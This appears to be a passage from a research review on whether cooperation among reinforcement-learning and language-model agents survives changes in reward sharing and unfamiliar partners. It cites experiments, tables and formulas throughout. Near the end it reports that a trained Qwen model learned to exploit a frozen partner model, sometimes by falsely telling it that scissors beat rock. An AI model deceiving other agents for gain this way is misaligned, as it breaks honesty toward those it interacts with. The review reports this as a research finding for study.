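The gradual boundary could still hide sharp changes in individual runs. Each point is an average of 30 runs, so if every run either cooperated fully or collapsed, the average would change smoothly as more runs collapsed. The softmax rule also makes cooperation change gradually. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent that values cooperating 0.3 more than defecting cooperates 95 per cent of the time, while one that values them equally cooperates half the time. Weng and Lee found that the average gap between the two values shrank towards zero as exploration increased. Their cut-off of 55 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from indifferent agents, so some of the populations they count as collapsed may have been indifferent between the two actions.

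Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to learn from 900 agents whose behaviour keeps changing. Giving the network both the current temperature and the training progress removed the decline, and cooperation instead rose slightly with exploration. Either signal alone helped only at some levels of exploration. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks also made the boundary less sensitive to strong exploration, but those agents cooperated so little overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the cut-off to 15 per cent.

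The margin calculated from payoffs can therefore overstate how much change a group will tolerate, because exploration uses up part of it. But each population trained under one fixed value of D, so the experiments did not test what happens when D changes after a group has learned to cooperate. A group that learned to cooperate at D = 0.10 might keep cooperating if D rose to 0.40, even though a new group would fail to learn cooperation at 0.40.

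### Training on many mixes at once

A designer who expects the reward mix to change can train agents on many mixes from the start, as Baker did by drawing new sharing weights every episode. The program first divides the agents into random groups. Within a group, it draws the weights each agent places on its own and the others' rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescales each agent's weights to sum to 1. When two agents share rewards, each therefore has an even chance of weighting its partner's reward above its own. In half of the episodes, two agents are in separate groups and share no rewards. They can't be sure when this has happened, because the weights they see are noisy.

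Baker tested the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 4 and −2. In training, each round had a one in ten chance of being the last. In the test, games lasted ten rounds, and the agents knew that they shared no rewards. Agents trained selfishly ended up defecting throughout. Agents trained on random reward mixes with noise learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when the maximum noise was higher. Baker reports the results as curves averaged over ten runs.

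These agents had learned to cooperate conditionally, defecting more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This helps explain how cooperation could last without sharing. If a partner responds to defection by defecting for the rest of the game, an agent that defects gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, and training games had an average of nine later rounds. Cooperating is then in a selfish agent's interest, but selfish learners rarely discover this because their partners start defecting too early. The random mixes seem to have led agents to an outcome that was already stable without sharing, which wouldn't be possible in a one-off public goods game.

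The noise had to differ between agents, because two agents that saw the same noisy weights ended up defecting. Reciprocity also never appeared when groups shared their rewards almost equally and saw the weights exactly, so training on a standard team reward would probably not have worked. In Harvest and Clean Up, by contrast, random reward mixes produced high collective rewards with or without noise.

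Cooperation that lasts without shared rewards isn't always good for every agent. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of three agents, agents trained with random mixes of individual and collective rewards died less often than selfish ones. But in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the deaths fell on a single agent, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition to keep it from the food.

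Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published Baker's paper, welcomed the method but criticized the evidence. One asked why agents go on cooperating when they know that they are selfish, and suggested that each may still be allowing for the possibility that its partner is unsure. Others objected that Baker compared the method only with selfish training, tested the prisoner's dilemma with a single set of payoffs, and gave the method no theoretical grounding. The single set of payoffs is the most serious gap for robustness, because Baker varied the reward mix widely but never made defection more tempting.

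The final version of the paper adds two later observations without supporting data. Agents generally did better in the test when they were told that their information was very uncertain, even though the weights they saw were correct. This fits the reviewer's suggestion that doubt about who shares with whom helps sustain cooperation. Baker also found that including negative weights in training, so that some agents were rewarded when others did badly, made agents keep track of reputations much more reliably.

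The test used frozen policies, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agents went on to train only on the selfish game. It is still stronger evidence than an ordinary frozen test, because half of the two-agent training episodes rewarded each agent only for its own results.

### Letting agents set their own mix

If agents can choose how much reward to share, they may gradually stop sharing. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave this choice to six agents playing Clean Up in three teams of two. Each agent split its weighting among its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. A second policy in each agent adjusted these weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes to raise the agent's own mixed reward.

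All six agents started with their full weight on the group's reward. By the end of training they earned an average of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept the starting weights. In one of the four trials, three agents cleaned the river and three picked apples until one cleaner switched to picking, which is a more productive division of labour. *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) reports a gain of 34.2 per cent from the same starting point.

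The evidence on drift is limited. In the trial that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, several agents shifted some weight to their own rewards, but none is described as becoming fully selfish. The 2025 results show that agents settled on different weights, but don't include the average. Drift is also hard to judge because an agent's weight on its own reward began at zero and could only rise, and the second policy chose at random a fifth of the time, so some self-interest would have appeared even without any incentive.

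Pickers, though, have an incentive to withdraw weight from the group, and cleaners don't. Suppose four pickers collect one apple each and two cleaners collect none. If everyone puts all their weight on the group, each receives 2/3 of an apple. A picker that withdraws keeps its whole apple, leaving the other five with 3/5 each. A cleaner has no apples to withdraw, and its share of the pool grows with the weight it puts on the group, so it does best by staying in. The trial fits this pattern, as two of the pickers put some weight on their own rewards, while one of the cleaners kept most of its weight on the group.

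If all four pickers stopped sharing their rewards, the cleaners would earn nothing and have no reason to clean, and the apples would stop growing. Choosing the mix is therefore a social dilemma of its own. The agents may have avoided this outcome because they recognised its effects on their later rewards, or because they had too little time to reach it. In the 2025 experiment, each second policy made only about 3,500 adjustments, while the behaviour of all six agents kept changing. Longer runs from several starting mixes would help distinguish these explanations. Radke and Tilbury planned to vary the starting mix, but the 2025 results cover only agents that began by sharing everything.

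A designer can avoid the risk by letting agents search for a reward mix and then holding it constant. Tilbury and Radke trained new agents with the reward weights earlier agents had learned. The new agents earned slightly more and divided the rewards more equally than agents that shared only with their teammates, the best arrangement known until then.

### Removing the shared reward

The most direct test of robustness would be to train agents on a shared reward until they cooperate, then continue training them on their individual rewards. No published study seems to have done this. Willis and colleagues did the reverse, starting with selfish training and gradually increasing how much reward the agents shared. *Avalon-M1* describes a language model trained only on collective rewards. Its cooperation in separate tests varied with incentives and enforcement, but those tests did not involve further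 training on individual rewards.

Willis and colleagues give a reason to expect cooperation to decline in Commons Harvest, the seven-agent apple game. They combined restrained policies, trained at the self-interest level s*, with greedy policies, trained without reward sharing, in every proportion. An agent always earned more with a greedy policy than with a restrained one, however many of the others were greedy. Agents that keep learning from their own apples should therefore be able to gain by abandoning restraint, if they explore enough to discover this.

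An experiment could start from groups that have learned restraint at s = 0.20, well below the estimated s* of 0.29 to 0.33. The experimenter would copy each group and run the copies under different conditions.

| Change to the copy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| s rises to 0.25 | Restraint continues |
| s rises to 0.40 | Restraint declines, unless cooperation is also stable above s* |
| s rises to 1 | Restraint declines and the patches die |
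| s rises to 1, with learning off | Behaviour stays the same |
| s stays at 0.20 and all rewards double | At most a brief disturbance |

Doubling the rewards disturbs the agents' predictions without changing their incentives, so it shows how much damage a sudden change does by itself. A group of four agents would be another useful control. Selfish groups of that size already kept their patches alive, so removing reward sharing should make little difference.

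The experimenter should also lower F in steps, through the same values that Willis and colleagues used when raising it. If cooperative groups keep cooperating until F is well below the level at which selfish groups began to cooperate, then maintaining cooperation requires less sharing than starting it. A designer could then start training with more sharing and reduce it later.

Slow unlearning could produce the same result, so each step has to last until behaviour stops changing, and at least two levels of exploration are necessary. Another check is to freeze six restrained agents and train the seventh on its own reward. If it soon learns to strip patches and earns more, the incentives do not sustain the others' restraint. The results should show each run separately, because averaging groups that collapse suddenly at different times makes the decline look gradual.

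The same design can test a change in payoffs. With s fixed at 0.20, the experimenter would gradually raise the reward for eating the last apple in a patch until the agents start eating it.

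## Does cooperation survive unfamiliar partners?

A group of agents that has learned to cooperate may encounter an unfamiliar agent that has not. The reward mix and payoffs stay the same, but the group now faces a policy it never trained with. The harm the unfamiliar agent does depends partly on why agents defect in that game, and a Schelling diagram helps to show this.

### Fear and greed

The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram shows how many of an agent's co-players cooperate. Two lines show the agent's payoff if it cooperates and if it defects. In the public goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 3, an agent that contributes alongside l others earns 0.6(l + 1), while one that keeps its unit earns 1 + 0.6l, so the defection line is always 0.4 higher.

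Agents have a reason to defect out of fear of being exploited if the defector's line is higher on the left, where few others cooperate, and out of greed if it is higher on the right, where most others cooperate. With two players, each line has only two points. The table uses the payoffs in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating.

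| Game | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 / 2 | 4 / 2 | Fear |
| Chicken | 2 / 0 | 3 / 5 | Greed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 / 1 | 3 / 5 | Both |

Sharing rewards may remove one motive for defecting before the other. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so fear disappears once the other-regarding weight F exceeds 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's reward by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so greed disappears only when F exceeds 2/3. In the stag hunt, no amount of sharing removes fear, because hunting the stag alone doesn't benefit a partner who is hunting hares.

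Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for their nine games by mixing cooperators, trained on the collective reward, with defectors, trained on their own rewards. All three versions of the apple harvest showed fear. In the open version, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns by eating the last apple in patch after patch. The cooperators tended to hold back while it ate, because they had learned to leave more apples uneaten. The closed version has two rooms, and a defector that empties one has to find the entrance to the other, so the game withstood one defector but not several.

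In Clean Up, the motive for defecting was greed instead. At least three agents have to clean the river before apples grow, so defecting becomes tempting only once enough others are cleaning. A newcomer to a group that already has enough cleaners can pick apples and leave the river to the residents.

In Guo and colleagues' harvest games, an agent earned more by cooperating if all its co-players cooperated. This conflicts with the results of Willis and colleagues, whose greedy policies always earned more than restrained ones. The two studies used different maps, and Willis and colleagues trained their restrained agents at the self-interest level, not on the fully collective reward. A Schelling diagram also compares only two policies, and an agent that leaves most patches alone but occasionally takes a last apple might earn more than either.

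### Why shared rewards can make agents exploitable

An agent trained on the collective reward has no reason to retaliate against a partner that always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, if the agent cooperates with this partner, it gets 0 and the partner gets 5, an average of 2.5. If it defects, both get 1. The agent's training reward is therefore higher when it is exploited. It also has no reason to retaliate at any F above 2/3, because cooperating is then the best reply to every partner, so training doesn't push the policy to depend on who the partner is.

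An agent also gets little practice in recognising defectors if all its partners have the same reward mix, because they learn to cooperate at about the same time and defectors become rare. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* describes this outcome in groups with shared rewards, where some agents take on the work that benefits the group and keep doing it however much the group's membership changes between episodes.

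Whether this is a fault depends on whose results matter. Against a partner that will always defect, cooperating produces a combined return of 5 and retaliating produces 2. A designer who cares about the total may therefore prefer the exploited agent, but an owner who cares about that agent's return won't. If the partner is still learning, unconditional cooperation teaches it to defect.

### Melting Pot's tests with strangers

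Melting Pot was built to measure how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and Du and colleagues count over 250 in the expanded version, across more than 50 games. Researchers train a "focal" population on a game, then measure its members' average return when they play with unfamiliar background agents. Agapiou and colleagues assume that the agents already know the game, so a low score should reflect the unfamiliar partners rather than an unfamiliar environment.

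The designers trained most background agents with reinforcement learning to behave in a particular way. In Clean Up, for example, one cleans only while other players are cleaning. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* why a population has to do well both as the majority and as the minority. One greedy visitor among many restrained residents may do little harm and earn a lot, but a group made up mostly of greedy agents ruins the resource. The tests also penalise populations split into full-time cleaners and full-time pickers, because a scenario may happen to draw only pickers.

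The 2023 contest used Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, and two games about planting and territory. It attracted more than 600 participants. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents and tested them on 22 public scenarios. For the final ranking, the organisers evaluated 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight of these teams beat the best earlier baseline.

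Some of those eight used hard-coded rules, while others combined imitation with reinforcement learning or reshaped the rewards. The contest therefore shows that agents can do better with unfamiliar partners than the baselines did, but the teams differed in too many other ways to show that training on a reward mix is how to achieve this.

The score also has a weakness as a measure of cooperation, because it counts only the focal agents' return. An agent that exploits trusting residents scores well when it is a visitor. The organisers tried to limit this by choosing scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while also benefiting the group. Their *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the entrants' returns with those of the background agents, and argues that this supports using other measures as well. *Beyond the high score* (2025) estimates a profile of social abilities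 for each entry, which predicts its performance in other Melting Pot tests. The Concordia Contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), applies the same principle to language-model agents.

### Do varied preferences help?

One way to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners is to vary the partners they train with. In the 2020 paper on social diversity, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing a new group of five for every episode. Each agent had a target angle for dividing rewards between itself and the others. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° aims for equal rewards, and one at 90° aims for all rewards to go to the others. All 30 agents had the same angle in 12 populations per game, while the angles varied around a mean in another 80.

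The table gives average group returns, with equality in brackets. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | Apple harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The uniform altruists harvested the most apples, but a few agents received most of the reward while the others worked for them. McKee and colleagues therefore preferred to compare the median agent's return, which was higher in varied populations than in uniform ones in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in the harvest game, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up).

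This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the populations' average angles differ too. The successful varied populations had a mean of 75°, an angle no uniform population had. The two designs share only one mean, 45°, and both kinds of population failed at Clean Up there. In the harvest, the varied populations were ahead by 98, with a standard deviation of 236. Among the varied populations with a high mean, a wider spread of angles went with slightly higher median returns in the harvest, but Clean Up showed no significant effect of this kind. All the agents were also tested within the population they had trained in, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

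Madhushani and colleagues later extended the work to Melting Pot's unseen partners. They simplified the preference to a weighted sum, in which the weight F is the tangent of the angle when there are two players. Their four partners had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, or weights of about −0.3, 0, 1.7 and 3.7, so two of them weighted the other player's reward above their own. They froze these partners and trained a selfish agent against them. For comparison, they trained another agent against four selfish partners.

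The test partners in the two-player games included some that always cooperated, some that always defected, and some that played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners | Trained on the test partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
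| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In the stag hunt, the agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate mainly with cooperators, whereas the agent trained with selfish partners always defected. But its score was only slightly higher, based on three training runs, and in two of the other games training with varied partners led to lower scores. In the mushroom game, adding earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training pool helped far more than varying the partners' preferences. It raised the scores to 0.76 with varied partners and 0.85 with selfish ones.

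In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect against everyone. Its training partners differed in how often they cooperated, but none of them changed its behaviour in response to the agent's. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so the agent gained nothing by telling them apart. It then also defected against tit-for-tat players, with whom it could have cooperated. For this game, training partners have to differ in how they respond to the agent as well as in how often they cooperate.

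### Working out who the partner is

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) added partners that respond. Its agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and learned only from their own rewards. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Agents were not told which partner they were facing.

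With this mixture, two different learning algorithms both arrived at cooperation between learners, averaged over ten runs. Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to infer a partner's strategy from the moves so far and to adapt during the game, with no change to its network.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion, which means steering an adaptable partner towards cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward.
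3. They let two extortionists train against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

Agents collapsed into mutual defection if they trained only with another learner instead of with varied partners, or if they were told at the start who their partner was. Baker's randomised preferences also worked best when agents were unsure about each other, which suggests that a little uncertainty gives agents a reason to watch what their partners do.

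The collapse leaves open whether established cooperation would last without varied partners. The agents without varied partners had trained that way from the start, and they had also missed an initial training stage on games between random strategies. An experimenter could test this by removing the varied partners after cooperation has formed. The third step gives some reason for optimism, since two agents that had already learned extortion reached cooperation while training only with each other.

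These results are evidence only about unfamiliar partners that use fixed strategies of the same general type as those in training. The second step also showed that, although the frozen agent could adapt to a partner it had never met, a partner that had trained specifically against it still took more than an equal share.

### Punishing and forgiving

Reciprocal Q-augmentation, which Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, builds the conditional response into the agent. The method works for two players and uses no shared reward. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates the partner's prospects by applying its own value function with the roles swapped:

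$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

Here s is the state of the game, $\hat a_j$ is the partner's predicted response, and α has much the same role as F. The agent also learns a hostile policy by changing the plus sign to a minus. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

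Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO. The table gives the two players' combined reward, both for this agent and for a version that never punishes. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with agent that never punishes | PPO with frozen switching agent | PPO with switching agent still learning | Maximum |
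|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that never punished earned 0.7, while its partner, a PPO learner, earned 3.7 because it had learned that it could defect without being punished. Against the switching agent, PPO learned to cooperate because defecting soon led to a period of punishment.

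The frozen version tests unfamiliar partners better, because the agent had trained only with a copy of itself before it met the PPO learner. But PPO was the only outside algorithm tested, and it can learn from punishment, unlike a defector with a frozen policy. Against such a defector, the switching agent would limit its losses, but it would keep returning to cooperation and being exploited until the next switch.

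Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where agents can temporarily disable each other with a beam. Combined reward was 14 with two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that never punished, although the ranges overlap. The switching agent fired about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative versions trained together. Disabling a partner also stops it from cleaning, and punishment does not help a partner that has failed to learn its role.

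### Caring about fairness

A preference for fairness can make an agent's generosity depend on how its partner is doing. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combine altruism with fairness in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript formatted for a 2022 conference and posted in July 2026. For two agents with positive returns, each one maximises

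$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

With ρ = 1, this is an ordinary reward mix. A smaller ρ makes unequal results less attractive. In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an even split of 4 apples is worth 2 to the agent, giving all 4 to the partner is worth 0.67, and keeping all 4 is worth 0.01.

The formula implies a value of F that changes with the division of rewards:

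$$F = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{R_{\text{self}}}{R_{\text{other}}}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

F is 2.3 when both agents have earned the same amount, but it falls to 0.8 when the partner has earned four times as much and to 0.4 when the partner has earned ten times as much. An agent with these preferences therefore has less reason than one with a fixed mix to help a free-rider.

In a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs. With an ordinary collective reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. However, the method uses the other agent's rewards, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on agents that had trained together. They also report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. A lower F gives an agent less reason to help an exploiter, but agents that rarely meet exploiters in training may never learn to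 withhold help.

A preference for fairness can also undermine cooperation when partners have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If both cooperate, they serve one and six years. If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, they serve three and five. Defecting shortens the second prisoner's sentence and narrows the gap from five years to two, so a dislike of inequality adds to the temptation. Demir and colleagues solve this by measuring each agent's reward against its own best and worst possible results. That works well when a designer knows every agent's range, but an agent that has just met a stranger may not know the stranger's range.

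### Caring without seeing rewards

Agents usually can't observe an unfamiliar partner's rewards, so they can't use most of the reward mixes that work in training. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) replace the partner's rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what other agents see and do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It uses these estimates in a standard social preference, such as an aversion to unequal rewards.

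Agents trained this way cooperated in all three games tested. In five-player Clean Up, the most productive group with access to true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none and two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The best group of inequality-averse agents using estimates collected about 12 per cent fewer, with each agent doing roughly a fifth of the work and getting roughly a fifth of the apples. In the apple harvest, estimates worked less well than true rewards, but the best agents using them still earned twice the return of selfish agents.

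The method removes one obstacle to cooperating with strangers but leaves others. During training, an agent still needs the other agents' observations and actions, which separate owners might not want to reveal. When Mohamed and colleagues limited every agent's view to a window around itself, the inequality-averse version collapsed. The method also assumes that all agents value outcomes the same way. In one test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly as the rest, and the estimates could not reflect this difference, though cooperation survived. The main experiments used the same agents in every episode, so it is unknown whether these preferences hold up among new partners.

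### Strangers and migrants

In Traulsen and Nowak's model of groups that split, migration raises how large a benefit cooperation must provide to evolve. A defecting visitor among cooperative residents in Melting Pot's scenarios resembles a migrant, and the open apple harvest seems to confirm that one such visitor can do a lot of damage.

This is only an analogy. The migrant in the model does harm by leaving more offspring than its neighbours, until its descendants replace them. The defector in the harvest leaves no offspring, and the residents' policies stay frozen. It does harm by destroying the apples, and how quickly it does so doesn't depend on others copying it. The migration term therefore can't predict how many strangers a trained group will tolerate.

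The analogy fails more clearly during training. In the model, more migration always makes cooperation harder, because cooperators treat everyone alike and can't learn from meeting a defector. Weis and colleagues' agents could learn from such meetings, and a steady supply of strangers was part of what made them cooperate. A designer who keeps a group closed to protect its cooperation may therefore leave it unprepared for defectors.

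## Do the same patterns appear in language-model agents?

The agents in the apple harvest start with random policies, so any restraint they show comes from the rewards they trained on. A language model has already learned from human text, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful, so it may cooperate before it has earned any reward in the game. Its reward mix is also often just an instruction in the prompt.

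*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), for example, gives each agent in a public goods game a "cooperation tendency" between 0 and 1. An agent at 0 should strongly prioritise its own payoff, and an agent at 1 should strongly prioritise fairness and the group's wellbeing. The number resembles the other-regarding weight F, but it doesn't specify how much of its own payoff an agent should give up for a given gain to the others. According to the prompt, it also doesn't rigidly determine what the agent does.

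Only training experiments can show how a reward changes a language model, because experiments with prompts test how a frozen model responds to a description of its interests.

### Training on individual and summed rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, each lasting several rounds:

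- The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the two actions.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and the values often differ between the two.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message and then claims a number of coins, and if the claims add up to too many, the coins are split in proportion to them.

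When each agent learned only from its own reward, every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Very little sharing should have been enough to remove that temptation. The reported payoffs imply that there are ten coins per round. If both players claim all ten, each gets five, which are worth 5 to the player with the losing hand and 50 to the other. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, it gives up 5 and its partner gains 50, so claiming nothing is its better choice at any F above 1/10.

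Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. Pairs of these agents earned 49.9 each per round, almost the maximum of 50, compared with 27.5 each for pairs of greedy agents. But when one of them met a greedy agent, it earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6. Their combined reward of about 68 is still higher than the 55 that two greedy agents earn, so an agent trained on the sum does better by cooperating even when it is exploited, as in the prisoner's dilemma. No published study seems to have trained language models on a range of mixes between purely individual and purely collective rewards, which would show whether the threshold of 1/10 holds for them.

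Piche and colleagues then left the rewards individual and changed the learning rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, works with advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage $A_t$. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage $B_t$:

$$A_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k\Big)B_t$$

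The factor in front of $B_t$ acts like an F that depends on recent history. It is positive if the agent has been doing better than expected and negative if it has been doing worse, so the agent learns to help a partner in the first case and hurt it in the second. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
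| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

These agents lose little to a greedy partner, but in Trust-and-Split they earn less with each other than agents trained on the sum do. Part of the shortfall comes from unstable training, since two of the eight runs produced greedy agents.

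A partner that trains specifically against the agent is the harder test. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock. The same kind of learner ended up cooperating when it trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent.

Varied partners mattered here, as they did for Weis and colleagues' agents. When agents trained without a pool of their own earlier versions to play against, Advantage Alignment fell back to the greedy level in Split No-Comm. All three runs also broke down on Olmo 3, the only model tried from outside the Qwen family. During training, the method needs the partner's advantages, which separate owners might not disclose.

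The individual-reward runs come closest so far to testing what happens when a shared reward is removed from cooperative agents. The models began with a weak tendency to cooperate, which came from their earlier training, and further training on individual rewards weakened it. Because of where that tendency came from and how weak it was, the runs don't show how long cooperation learned from a shared reward would last.

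### Contributing whatever the stakes

Untrained models can look more cooperative than they are. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Contributions are never returned, so the group does best to contribute nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 units, or 20 each if split equally, when p is above 1/2.

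Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. No reward mix can explain the contributions at zero risk, because they lower the contributor's payoff and benefit nobody, so even a fully collective agent would keep its units. Strong risk aversion could explain contributions at low risk, but not at zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered to them. The table gives the average contribution per player in groups of six copies of the same model, with neutrally worded rules in every case.

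| Model | No goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The instruction stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to a full share at high risk. At p = 0.1, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly gave the right answer when asked which of these plans paid more, then contributed much the same at low and high risk anyway. (Huynh and colleagues asked these questions in games without the selfish goal.)

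Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time because each player paid exactly its share, but this habit left no margin for a player who paid less. When one copy of Qwen, which tends to pay nothing in the last round, replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok could still reach the target with a Qwen player because they pay more than they need to.

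In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), recent models almost always defected, which seems to contradict these results. But this benchmark told every model to maximise its own points, and its basic games lasted one round. Six models played four social dilemmas, first without help and then under rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, average payoffs were as follows:

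| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's past play | 0.32 |
| The same, with the past partners' histories too | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 0.80 |

Contracts are the closest of these to sharing rewards. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so a reward mix would need F above 1/2 to make cooperation the best choice. If each player agrees to pay a cooperating partner more than 1, cooperation is the best choice even at F = 0. However, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts can't distinguish all relevant future circumstances, some welfare loss remains that no common mechanism can remove. It therefore also considers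 agents that weigh others' welfare alongside their own, which is the idea behind a reward mix.

The drop from 0.59 to 0.32 or less shows that cooperation weakened when partners kept changing, even though their records were visible. Tewolde and colleagues found that models in those games were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, a tendency that undermines conditional cooperation among strangers.

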